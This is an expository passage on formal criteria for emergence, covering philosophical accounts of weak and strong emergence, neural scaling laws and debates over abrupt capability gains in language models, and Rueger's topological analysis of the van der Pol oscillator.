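# Formal criteria for emergence and sharp capability gains in scaled language models

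## Background: emergence, scaling and what it means to compare systems

Emergence is the appearance of properties or behaviour that are new relative to a stated comparison class, which may be the parts of a system, the same system at an earlier time, or smaller systems of the same kind. McKenzie's *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across physics, biology and computer science, gives the example of a piece of solid gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not.

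Philosophers and physicists ask when a property counts as emergent, since many things are surprising or complicated without being new in any interesting sense. Machine-learning researchers ask more narrowly whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gain abilities abruptly as developers make them bigger. Both groups have to decide what to compare and how to measure it, and that decision can affect the answer. The two literatures are mostly separate, and this parallel is an observation about them rather than a result in either.

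### The word and its history

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the general notion of emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. For example, a tornado depends at every moment on the dust and debris that compose it, but a meteorologist can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics.

Philosophers describe the dependence with two terms, reduction and supervenience. Reduction is the derivation of one theory from another; the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, whom McKenzie quotes, takes it to be "essentially, deduction". Supervenience means that there can be no higher-level difference without a lower-level one. If moods supervene on brain states, for example, two people in different moods must differ somewhere in their brains. Supervenience alone does not provide a derivation, because the lower-level facts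 may fix the higher-level ones without anyone being able to work out how. Roughly, philosophers call emergence weak when such a derivation exists in principle and strong when it does not.

John Stuart Mill started the modern debate in 1843 by arguing that the behaviour of living things is not simply the sum of what their elements do. George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergence" in 1875 and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, already linked it to the question of whether reduction is possible. Samuel Alexander held in 1920 that investigators must accept a new quality such as life with "natural piety", since it cannot be explained. C. D. Broad made the claim precise in 1925 by arguing that even complete knowledge of the parts, taken alone or in other wholes, would not allow anyone to deduce the characteristic properties of the whole they form. According to the Stanford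 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this British school declined soon after Broad, when quantum chemistry and molecular biology weakened the boundaries between levels, and interest revived in the 1970s with the study of non-linear complex systems. The physicist Philip Anderson, in *More Is Different* (1972), fully accepted reduction but denied that knowing the fundamental laws enables anyone to "reconstruct the universe" from them. Physicists had known all the laws needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it. Anderson's article does not contain the word "emergence"; McKenzie dates his first printed use of it to 1981. Jason Wei and colleagues cited the article in 2022 when they called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the researchers' choice of score produces the apparent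 jumps.

Broad compared a whole with its parts, whereas Wei and colleagues compared a large model with smaller ones, which are not parts of it. An ability could therefore be new by their test without posing the kind of puzzle that worried Broad.

### Language models and the fall of loss with scale

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Given "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The per-token probability is the probability it assigns to the correct next token.

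Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training changes them a little at a time so that the model assigns more probability to the token that actually came next. Developers often save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers test one model at many stages.

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. (FLOPs here means a count of operations, while hardware makers use FLOPS for operations per second.) Kaplan and colleagues estimate about six operations per parameter per training token, with one multiplication and one addition to run the model forwards and about four more operations to work out the corrections to its parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300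 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, takes minus the natural logarithm, and averages over the $n$ tokens of the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. One that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that guessed uniformly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. In general, a loss of $L$ corresponds to a geometric mean probability of $e^{-L}$ per correct token. Lowering the loss per token by $\Delta L$ multiplies the probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens by $e^{n\Delta L}$ (Hanada, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), so a drop of 0.1 makes a given 100-token text about 22,000 times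 more probable.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls with scale along a power law. Where the number of parameters $N$ is the only bottleneck, their fit is

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.95. Going from 100 million parameters to a billion lowers it from 2.83 to 2.38, which raises the typical per-token probability from about 6 percent to about 9 percent. Halving the loss takes roughly ten thousand times more parameters, or about a million times more compute, for which the corresponding exponent is 0.050. The law was useful because it was regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers could train small models and forecast the loss of an expensive one.

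A power law that runs all the way to zero cannot be right, because text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted more than 400 models with a formula that has a floor:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the entropy of the text, which is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The other two terms are the loss added by using a finite model and by training it on a finite number of tokens.

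Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected influential advice on how to use additional compute. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and a training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Part of the error came from using the same schedule for the learning rate, the size of the adjustments in training, in every run. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. To check their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same amount of compute as the earlier model Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

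The Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed compute budget. Others have replicated the finding that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), but the best ratio seems to depend on the quality of the text.

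Scale can mean parameters, training tokens or compute, so a claim that an ability appears "at scale" needs to specify which. Gopher, for example, has more parameters than Chinchilla, but Chinchilla was trained on more tokens, and the two used about the same compute. If Chinchilla had an ability that Gopher lacked, that ability would seem to appear with scale on a plot against training tokens and disappear with scale on a plot against parameters.

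Within the tested ranges, the smooth fall of loss is about as well established as any finding in the field. The power laws used to describe it are less certain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models, since their slopes can differ between ranges, and according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), why the loss follows a power law is still unsettled. The pattern does not seem specific to language. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), models trained to predict the next step of random walks gave power-law fits nearly as good as those for natural text.

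Abilities need not improve smoothly as loss falls. Performance on particular tasks has proved harder to forecast than loss, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives one reason, which is that on some capabilities the smaller models all perform alike, so their results show no trend to extrapolate. The argument about emergence in language models began with scores that stayed flat over a long range of scale and then climbed, while loss fell steadily.

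### Distance, topology and convergence

We need a definition of closeness to say that two systems are nearly alike or that a curve is abrupt. The most familiar kind is a distance, which assigns a number to every pair of objects. This number is zero only when the two objects are the same, and it does not depend on their order. The distance from A to C is also never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The objects can be things other than places, such as words. If the distance between two words of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, "cat" and "cot" are at distance 1.

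In mathematics, a metric is a distance, a rule that compares any two objects of some kind. Machine learning researchers use the word for a score, a rule that turns a model's outputs on a task into a number, such as accuracy, the share of answers that are right. From here on, "distance" has the mathematical meaning and "metric" always means a score.

There is more than one reasonable way to measure the distance between two curves. Suppose two thermometers record the temperature of a room for a day. The first reads 1 degree too high throughout, and the second is exact except for six minutes when it is off by 10 degrees. The first record is closer to the true curve if we measure the largest gap (1 degree against 10), but the second is closer if we measure the average gap over the day (about 0.04 degrees against 1). Someone storing vaccines in the room should care about the largest gap, and someone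 computing a monthly mean should care about the average.

Sometimes the exact distances between points matter less than what comes arbitrarily close to what. A topology specifies only the latter, including which sequences converge, and to what, and which functions are continuous. Two different distances can share a topology. For example, straight-line distance and distance along a street grid differ for every diagonal journey, but any sequence of points that converges to a target under one also converges to it under the other. Some topologies do not come from any distance.

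Whether a sequence of curves converges can depend on whether we measure the distance between curves by their largest gap or their average gap, because the two distances define different topologies. Take the curves $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on, for $x$ between 0 and 1. The area under $x^n$ is $1/(n+1)$, so the average gap between these curves and the flat line at zero shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The largest gap stays at 1, because every curve reaches height 1 at $x = 1$.

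Continuity depends on the same choice. A function is continuous at an input if, for any tolerance, however small, all inputs close enough to that one give outputs within the tolerance of its output. "Close enough" is defined only once a topology has been chosen. In an extreme case, if any two different objects are defined to be exactly 1 apart, no object is close to any other, and every function on those objects is continuous, whatever its graph looks like.

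Ten trained models give ten points on a plot of score against scale, and a continuous curve can pass through any ten such points. The same is true of any finite number of models, so their scores cannot show a discontinuity. An "abrupt" gain in a language model's capability therefore has to mean one that is steep by some stated standard.

A sequence of functions can converge pointwise or uniformly, and the difference affects what the limit can look like. Convergence is pointwise if, at each input taken separately, the values approach the value of the limit. It is uniform if the largest gap between the function and the limit, over all inputs, shrinks to zero. On the interval from 0 to 1, the powers of $x$ converge pointwise to a function that is 0 everywhere below 1 and equals 1 at 1. The convergence is not uniform, because however high the power, its value is still close to 1 at some inputs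 just below 1. The hundredth power, for example, is about 0.00003 at $x = 0.9$, but 0.37 at 0.99 and 0.90 at 0.999.

So every curve in this sequence is continuous, but the limit has a jump. The convergence therefore cannot be uniform, because a uniform limit of continuous functions is always continuous. A similar pattern appears when matter freezes or becomes magnetic. Anderson describes these phase transitions as mathematically sharp in the limit of infinitely many particles, which no actual piece of matter reaches.

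## Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers and complexity scientists have defined weak and strong emergence more precisely, but their definitions conflict, so a textbook example of strong emergence for one author can be trivial for another.

### The main definitions

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers systems whose small parts change from moment to moment according to a rule. He calls a large-scale state of such a system weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rule and the external conditions (such as the starting state) "but only by simulation", meaning by working through the system's history step by step.

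Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. It is easy to see from this rule that a square of four living cells never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, spreads, scatters debris and sends out gliders, which are small patterns that travel diagonally. It settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau counts its finite size as weakly emergent because, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to run it.

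That verdict is provisional, because the definition requires that no shortcut exists and Bedau does not prove this for the R pentomino. He does have the general result that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle, because a universal computer can be built inside the Game of Life. But a particular pattern could still have a shortcut.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower-level domain, and strongly emergent if those truths are not deducible, even in principle, from the truths of that domain. Gliders in Conway's Game of Life are weakly emergent because few people would expect them from the game's rules, though they can be deduced from those rules.

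Something can be weakly emergent in one of the two senses but not the other. A sheet of paper 0.1 millimetres thick, folded in half 42 times, would be about 440,000 kilometres thick, which is more than the distance to the Moon. Most people don't expect this, but one multiplication gives the answer, so Bedau's definition excludes it. Conversely, the fate of the R pentomino is still weakly emergent under his definition even once everyone knows it.

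Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes two kinds of emergence by causal powers, which are what a feature contributes to the effects a thing can have. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass. In both kinds of emergence, a higher-level feature depends on a physical feature that occurs at the same time, but is distinct from it and has its own causal role. In Weak emergence, the higher-level feature has only some of the physical feature's powers. For example, thirst and the brain state underlying it can both send someone to the tap, but that brain state can also produce a particular scanner reading that a different brain state underlying thirst would not. In Strong emergence, the higher-level feature has at least one power that the physical feature lacks. Weak emergence is compatible with physicalism, the view that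 everything in nature depends completely on the physical, but Strong emergence is not.

### A weight, a traffic jam and consciousness

Suppose someone bolts three 3 kg pieces together into a 9 kg weight. None of the pieces weighs 9 kg, so the weight satisfies the popular slogan that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Emergentists do not accept such cases, however, and the philosopher Alexander Rueger notes that they usually call the property "resultant" instead. Addition gives the total without any simulation, and nobody finds it unexpected. Wilson allows the lower level to include combinations of its own entities, so the three pieces taken together, with their total mass, already belong to it. (Even mass is not always a plain sum. As Artime and De Domenico (2022), in *From the origin of life to pandemics*, point out, the forces that bind an atomic nucleus make its mass differ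 from the total for its separate protons and neutrons.)

A traffic jam is harder to classify. It can drift backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, which is unexpected if one knows only how individual drivers behave. This drift still follows from what all the drivers do, so it is weakly rather than strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. Under Bedau's definition, the answer depends on which fact about the jam we mean. If an engineer can calculate from drivers' reaction times how dense traffic must be before jams form, then the existence of jams is not weakly emergent, though where and when a particular jam forms may be. The jam fits Wilson's definition of Weak emergence well, because it persists as cars join at the back and leave at the front, and its power to delay an ambulance is also a power of the cars in it at the time.

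Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically coherent. He still expects that duplicating a brain would duplicate its experiences, but only because additional laws of nature link the physical to the mental. If he is right, consciousness falls outside Bedau's definition, which covers only large-scale states that consist wholly of the states of the parts.

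Wilson finds it plausible that some conscious states are Weakly emergent. She rejects the existing arguments that any are Strongly emergent but leaves this open as an empirical possibility. She does argue that free will is Strongly emergent. Her disagreement with Chalmers is partly about how to define strong emergence. He allows for a strongly emergent quality with no physical effects, while Wilson requires a new power, which a quality without effects would lack.

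### Do strongly emergent causes compete with physical ones?

Bedau complained that strong emergence is "uncomfortably like magic", and that its defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers from about 25 years earlier. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim set out a more precise objection in *Emergence: Core ideas and issues* (2006). Suppose that an emergent property M, such as a pain, causes another emergent property M\*, such as a wish to lie down, and that M and M\* emerge from brain states P and P\* respectively. The argument runs as follows.

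1. An emergent property occurs whenever its physical base does. Given P\*, the wish will occur, whatever happened beforehand.
2. So the pain can cause the wish only by causing P\*. (Likewise, people who want to stop a pain take ibuprofen, which changes its physical base.) This is downward causation, from a higher-level property to a physical one.
3. The physical world is causally closed. *The Downward Causation Argument against Emergentism* (2023) quotes Kim's formulation: "If a physical event has a cause, it has a physical cause." The obvious physical cause of P\* is P.
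4. If P is sufficient to cause P\*, then the pain is not a further cause of it, unless P\* has two independent causes, like a window that two stones hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break it.
5. It is implausible that every effect of an emergent property has two causes in this way. Even if it did, the emergent property would contribute nothing that its base did not.

The pain therefore seems to cause nothing. Kim also rules out a chain in which P causes the pain and the pain causes P\*, because a base does not cause what emerges from it.

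A strong emergentist can reply by rejecting causal closure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts of strong emergence are inconsistent with closure, so an argument that assumes it will not persuade strong emergentists. Zhok (2019), in *Making room for emergence*, also argues that Kim's use of the principle is unwarranted. Kim's second argument does not assume closure. If the laws of nature make P sufficient for the pain, and the pain sufficient for P\*, then P is sufficient for P\*. The emergentist can accept this but point out that these laws include laws about pain. Physics alone would then not predict P\*, and the pain would help explain why P leads to it.

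Kim's argument shows that if pains have new powers over matter, some particles in brains must move in ways that cannot be predicted from the laws governing particles elsewhere. It does not show that strong emergence is incoherent. Chalmers thinks downward causation is coherent, but he did not know of any clear examples and considered some interpretations of quantum measurement the likeliest place to find one. Wilson's Weak emergence avoids the problem because a power that the pain shares with its base cannot compete with that base.

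### A parity constraint on three bits

In *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety* (2004), the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam tried to define strong emergence mathematically, without involving the mind. He considered three bits, each ON or OFF, with the constraint that the number of ON bits must be odd. Four of the eight combinations satisfy it: three with a single ON bit and one with all three ON. If these four are equally likely, each bit is ON half the time, and each pair of bits shows all four of its combinations equally often. Someone who watched only one or two of the bits would therefore take them for fair coins, however long they watched, even though any two bits determine the third.

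Bar-Yam measures this by how much information the bits share. The table compares his case with two simpler ones, calculated the same way.

| Three bits | Total information | In one bit only | Shared by exactly two | Shared by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies of one bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd number ON | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The three-way term is negative because it is the information two of the bits share before we see the third, minus the information they share afterwards. Beforehand they share none. If the third is ON, the other two must match, and if it is OFF, they must differ, so once we see it, they share one bit of information.

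Bar-Yam's "multiscale variety" V(k) adds up the information shared by k or more bits, which gives (2, 2, −1) here. For ten bits, it oscillates between positive and negative values and reaches a magnitude of 126, although the whole system holds only nine bits of information. Bar-Yam treats oscillations with negative values as the signature of strong emergence, and expects them wherever a constraint applies to a whole but not in the same way to its parts. His examples include high-density traffic and an organisation with a fixed total budget.

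This is not strong emergence in Chalmers's sense. Anyone who knows which combinations of all three bits are possible can deduce the constraint, and a simple circuit that sets the third bit by comparing the other two will produce it. Chalmers mentions a closely related circuit, the XOR gate, as something whose properties follow obviously from its parts. Bar-Yam proves that observing the parts separately, or even in pairs, can miss a fact about the whole. Broad made a more demanding claim, about deduction rather than observation.

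### Scope and resolution in place of levels

Many accounts describe emergent properties as belonging to a higher "level". Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, objects that this is circular when the levels are defined by their emergent properties. He replaces "level" with "scope" and "resolution". Scope is the set of components and the span of time that a description covers. Resolution is the smallest difference that the description can capture. A zoom lens changes both at once, which may be why people confuse the two.

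If two descriptions have the same scope and differ only in resolution, the coarse one can be derived from the fine one by removing detail. Any property visible in the coarse description is therefore already present in the fine one, though it may be very hard to find. Ryan calls such a property weakly emergent and regards it as a limitation of the observer. If the descriptions have the same resolution but different scope, the broader one can contain a property absent from every narrower one, which he calls a novel emergent property.

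One of Ryan's examples is a Möbius strip made of triangles. The strip has only one side, but removing any triangle leaves a surface with two. Another example is a method for sharing a secret. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person's point alone is compatible with every possible height.

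The 9 kg total is awkward for this proposal because no smaller set of the three pieces has that mass, so it literally meets the definition of a novel emergent property. Ryan excludes sums and averages because they ignore how the components are arranged, and he holds that emergent properties must come from structure. This gives the answer most people want, but it follows from the requirement of structure rather than from the definition itself.

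### Facts about observers and facts about the world

Under an epistemic definition, whether something is emergent depends on what someone knows or can work out, while an ontological definition is meant to apply regardless of what anyone knows. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a cleverer observer of the same system and check whether the system's behavior still counts as emergent.

Chalmers's weak emergence is epistemic by this test. In notes from 1990 appended to his paper, he called emergence "a psychological property". His definition of strong emergence refers to deduction by an ideal reasoner, and he takes the failure of such deduction as evidence of additional laws of nature. Wilson defines both of her kinds of emergence ontologically. One of her reasons, according to *Emergence’s Collapse Problem*, is that deduction can also fail in cases uncontroversially compatible with physicalism.

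Bedau and Ryan disagree about whether weak emergence depends on the observer. Bedau says that his definition concerns which derivations exist, and that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate the R pentomino, a pattern in the Game of Life, to find out how it develops. Ryan replies in effect that a limit on deduction is still a limit on observers, even if no observer could overcome it. They could agree on every fact about the Game of Life and still disagree about this. Bedau's reading seems to fit his definition better, because whether a shortcut to simulation exists does not depend on the observer.

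### How different counts as new

None of these definitions settles how different a behaviour must be to count as new. Bedau's can apply to any definable large-scale state, including a shapeless scatter of cells. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* therefore also requires large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that some description of them is shorter than a full list of their details. But a description can be slightly shorter or much shorter. Wilson's Strong emergence requires a new power, and it is unclear whether a slightly stronger version of an old power counts as new.

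Bar-Yam's measure has the same difficulty once the constraint is imperfect. If the number of ON bits is odd 99 percent of the time, and the bits are otherwise random, the three-way term is about −0.92. At 60 percent it is about −0.03, and it reaches zero only at 50 percent, so either even the slightest tendency counts as strongly emergent or someone has to choose a cut-off. Ryan concedes that there is no sharp boundary between emergent and non-emergent for statistical or vague properties. A traffic jam is surely one of these, since no particular number of slow cars makes a jam.

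Butterfield adds in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* that the right comparison class is open to question, and that even once it is fixed, judgements about which behaviour is "striking" are likely to be subjective. Other proposals try to supply a standard of difference. Rueger looks for a change in the topology of a system's behaviour, Butterfield for novelty that appears in a limit, and Samuel Fletcher for novelty relative to an explicit similarity structure.

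## Novelty as a change in the topology of behaviour

In *Physical Emergence, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Rueger (2000) holds, roughly, that a small change in a system produces something novel if it changes the topology of the system's behaviour. He wanted a definition of novelty that does not depend on anyone's surprise and that excludes mere changes in the value of an existing property. For example, an object that goes from 9 kg to 10 kg gains the property of weighing 10 kg, but it had a weight all along. He means this as an account of weak emergence, and his novel properties have no causal powers beyond those of the parts in their arrangement.

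### Rueger's definition and the van der Pol oscillator

Rueger's main example is an electrical circuit described by van der Pol's equation, which scientists also used early on to model the heartbeat:

$$x'' - \eta(1 - x^2)\,x' + x = 0$$

Here $x$ is an oscillating quantity such as a voltage, $x'$ is its rate of change, and $x''$ is the rate of change of $x'$. The damping strength $\eta$ (eta) is a control parameter, meaning a feature of the system that its own dynamics do not determine. The middle term removes energy, as friction does, when $|x| > 1$, and adds energy from an outside supply when $|x| < 1$.

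The state of the circuit at any moment is a pair of numbers, $x$ and $x'$, so we can draw it as a point in a plane called the phase space. The point traces a trajectory as time passes, and all the possible trajectories together make up the phase portrait.

With $\eta = 0$, every trajectory except the state of rest is a closed curve around the origin, and the oscillation keeps whatever amplitude it starts with. With any positive $\eta$, however small, only one closed curve remains, called the limit cycle. Every other trajectory except the state of rest approaches it from inside or outside.

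Two phase portraits are topologically equivalent if a one-to-one map, continuous in both directions, carries the trajectories of one onto those of the other. Such a map can stretch a portrait as if it were drawn on a rubber sheet, but cannot tear or glue it. Closed curves stay closed when stretched, so a portrait full of them cannot become a portrait with just one.

A system is structurally stable if every system close enough to it has an equivalent portrait. The undamped circuit is not structurally stable, because the slightest positive damping removes all but one of its closed curves. A change like this in the portrait is called a bifurcation, and the parameter value at which it happens is called a bifurcation value.

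Rueger calls the system before the change the reference system. A property of the changed system is novel if it meets two conditions:

1. The reference system, which differs only in the value of the control parameter, does not have the property.
2. The behaviour in which the property shows itself is topologically inequivalent to the behaviour of the reference system.

When $\eta$ rises from 0 to 0.1, having a limit cycle meets both conditions, but oscillating does not, since the undamped circuit also oscillates. When $\eta$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the period of the limit cycle increases from about 6.38 to 6.42 units of time, but both portraits have one limit cycle and are equivalent. Rueger calls this second kind of change merely resultant, like the extra kilogram.

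Inequivalence is symmetric, so which system counts as novel depends on the choice of reference system. Rueger calls emergence diachronic when the reference system is the same system at an earlier time. A circuit tuned from $\eta = 0$ to 0.5 therefore acquires a novel property, while an identical circuit built with $\eta = 0.5$ has nothing novel compared with its own past. A circuit whose damping falls to zero also acquires a novel ability to keep whatever amplitude it has.

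The definition also depends on what "equivalent" means. In an appendix, Rueger writes the condition as an equation that, taken strictly, requires the map to preserve the timing of the motion as well as the trajectories' shape. Two limit cycles with different periods would then be inequivalent, and the step from 0.5 to 0.6 would count as novel after all. His example works only if the map may ignore timing. The map must still preserve the direction of travel, because the portrait for $\eta = -0.1$ is the portrait for $\eta = 0.1$ with every arrow reversed, and the two would otherwise be equivalent.

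### Close for a short time, far apart for a long one

For small $\eta$, the circuit produces nearly a sine wave whose amplitude $A$ changes slowly. A standard approximation averages the gains and losses of energy over each cycle, which gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{2}A\left(1 - \frac{A^2}{4}\right)$$

The amplitude grows if it is below 2 and shrinks if it is above 2, so the limit cycle has amplitude 2. If the circuit starts with amplitude 1, the solution is

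$$A^2 = \frac{4}{1 + 3e^{-\eta t}}$$

| Damping $\eta$ | Amplitude at t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 500 | t = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

A cycle takes about 6.3 units of time. With $\eta = 0.01$, the amplitude rises by only 4 percent in the first cycle and a half, up to t = 10. By t = 500, after about 80 cycles, it has nearly doubled. Reducing the damping only delays this growth. At any fixed time the amplitude approaches 1 as $\eta$ approaches 0, but for every positive $\eta$ it eventually approaches 2. The convergence is therefore pointwise but not uniform, as with the powers of $x$ on the interval from 0 to 1.

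Whether the damped and undamped circuits are close thus depends on how long we compare them. The damped solutions converge uniformly to the undamped one over any fixed, finite period, but not over unlimited time. Rueger's criterion covers unlimited time because a phase portrait contains complete trajectories. Someone who needs the circuit for only ten units of time could reasonably use the finite-time standard instead. *Similarity Structure and Diachronic Emergence* (Fletcher, 2020) later reanalysed the oscillator using an explicit similarity structure.

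### Irreducibility

Emergentists traditionally required emergent properties to be irreducible as well as novel. Rueger uses "reduction" in a sense common among physicists, in which a general theory reduces to a more special one if its solutions converge uniformly to the special theory's as some parameter approaches a limit. (Philosophers usually say the reverse, that the special theory reduces to the general one.) Special relativity reduces to classical mechanics in this sense. At speeds below a tenth of the speed of light, the classical formula for momentum is wrong by at most about half a percent, and lowering this maximum speed makes the error smaller.

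The van der Pol oscillator does not reduce to the undamped one in this way. The obvious method is to add small corrections to the undamped solution. For a starting amplitude of 1, the main correction turns $\cos t$ into $(1 + \tfrac{3}{8}\eta t)\cos t$. With $\eta = 0.01$, this is accurate at t = 10, but it gives an amplitude of 2.88 instead of 1.98 at t = 500, and 19.75 instead of 2.00 at t = 5,000. At this level of approximation, the growing term comes from the slow growth of the amplitude itself. Rueger attributes it to a frequency that depends on the amplitude, but the shift in frequency is much smaller, of order $\eta^2$.

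Despite this kind of irreducibility, one can still deduce the limit cycle from the equation. The averaging calculation gives its amplitude in a few lines without simulation, so the cycle is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Sartenaer (2015), in *Synchronic Vs. Diachronic Emergence*, defines emergence by non-explainability and compares his account with those based on topological inequivalence. The limit cycle seems a poor candidate for emergence by his standard, because the equation explains it.

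Irreducibility and novelty do not always occur together, although Rueger argues that they do and stops distinguishing them partway through his paper. A slightly fast clock is a counterexample. If it gains a second a day, it is almost indistinguishable from a perfect clock today, but in about 59 years it will be six hours ahead, with its hour hand pointing the opposite way. A clock that gains less each day will take longer to get that far ahead. As the daily gain shrinks to zero, the fast clock's behaviour therefore does not converge uniformly to the perfect clock's over unlimited time, even though the hands of both clocks go round the same circle and the topology is unchanged.

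The same thing happens in Rueger's own example of a merely resultant change. Limit cycles with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.51$ have slightly different periods, so after about 800 oscillations they are half a cycle out of step. If we compare the solutions moment by moment, even this change is irreducible. Rueger could avoid the problem by comparing only the size and shape of the oscillations, not their timing. The change from 0.5 to 0.51 would then be reducible, but the change from 0 to any small positive value would still be irreducible.

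### Emergence at a single time

Rueger also defines synchronic emergence, which compares a whole system with its main part at a single time. In the lightly damped circuit, he treats the undamped oscillator as the main part and the damping as an added disturbance. The behaviour of the whole is resultant if the main part approximates the whole uniformly, and synchronically emergent otherwise.

An equivalent test is whether the order of two limits matters. In the averaging formula, the amplitude is 1 if we let $\eta$ go to zero and then let time go to infinity, but 2 if we take the limits in the opposite order. The limit cycle is therefore synchronically emergent with respect to the undamped oscillator.

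Rueger considers the objection that the undamped oscillator is the wrong main part and that a better analysis would find one that works, and answers it with a simpler case, the equation $\varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it has one solution near 0.99 and another near −101. If we set $\varepsilon$ to zero to get an easier equation, only $x = 1$ is left, and small corrections to it will never lead to the other solution. To find that one, we have to change the scale and work with $\varepsilon x$ instead of $x$. The oscillator similarly needs two time scales, $t$ for the individual oscillations and $\eta t$ for the slow drift in amplitude. Rueger concludes that the better analysis has already left the lower level, because it brings in a second scale. This will persuade only those who accept that a second time scale amounts to a second level, even though the same equation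 governs both.

### Trivial changes that count and large ones that do not

Suppose a circuit that oscillates once a second has $\eta = 10^{-12}$. If it starts with amplitude 1, the amplitude will grow by less than one part in ten thousand in the first year and will take about 25,000 years to reach 1.98. The circuit would fail long before it visibly differed from an undamped one, yet its limit cycle is novel by Rueger's definition.

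The opposite problem arises when the damping is heavy. At $\eta = 10$ the oscillation no longer resembles a sine wave, because the circuit changes slowly for a while and then jumps. A cycle takes about 19 units of time, three times as long as at $\eta = 0.5$. The portrait still has exactly one limit cycle, which every other trajectory except rest approaches, so it is equivalent to the portrait at 0.5. Someone could raise the damping gradually from 0.5 to 10, and nothing would count as novel at any point.

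Although the jerky, heavily damped oscillation is merely resultant compared with a moderately damped one, Rueger's synchronic definition counts it as emergent relative to the slow portion of its own motion. He treats this portion as the main part and isolates it by setting $1/\eta^2$ to zero in a rescaled version of the equation. The slow motion never repeats, whereas the full system's motion does.

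The philosopher Max Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, adopts topological inequivalence as a mathematical criterion of qualitative difference but thinks it is too strong to be a requirement. His counterexample is a gas that obeys the van der Waals equation. Above a critical temperature, its pressure falls steadily as its volume grows. Below that temperature, the curve of pressure against volume has a dip and a bump, and the gas can turn into a liquid. Kistler regards this change as qualitative but not topological, because either curve can be bent into the other.

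Whether the topology changes in this example depends on what we compare. If we fix the pressure, the equation has only one solution for the volume at any temperature above the critical one, but it can have three below it. No one-to-one map can turn one solution into three, so by this comparison the topology does change. Rueger himself cites the transition from gas to liquid as another case of emergence.

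Kistler also applies the criterion to colour vision. Wavelengths of light lie along a line, with violet at one end and red at the other, while perceived colours lie roughly on a circle, where violet and red are close together. A line segment and a circle are topologically different, since removing a point from the middle of the segment cuts it in two, while removing any point from the circle leaves it in one piece. However, light of a single wavelength cannot produce the purples that close the circle. Without them, the perceived colours form an arc, which is topologically the same as a line segment.

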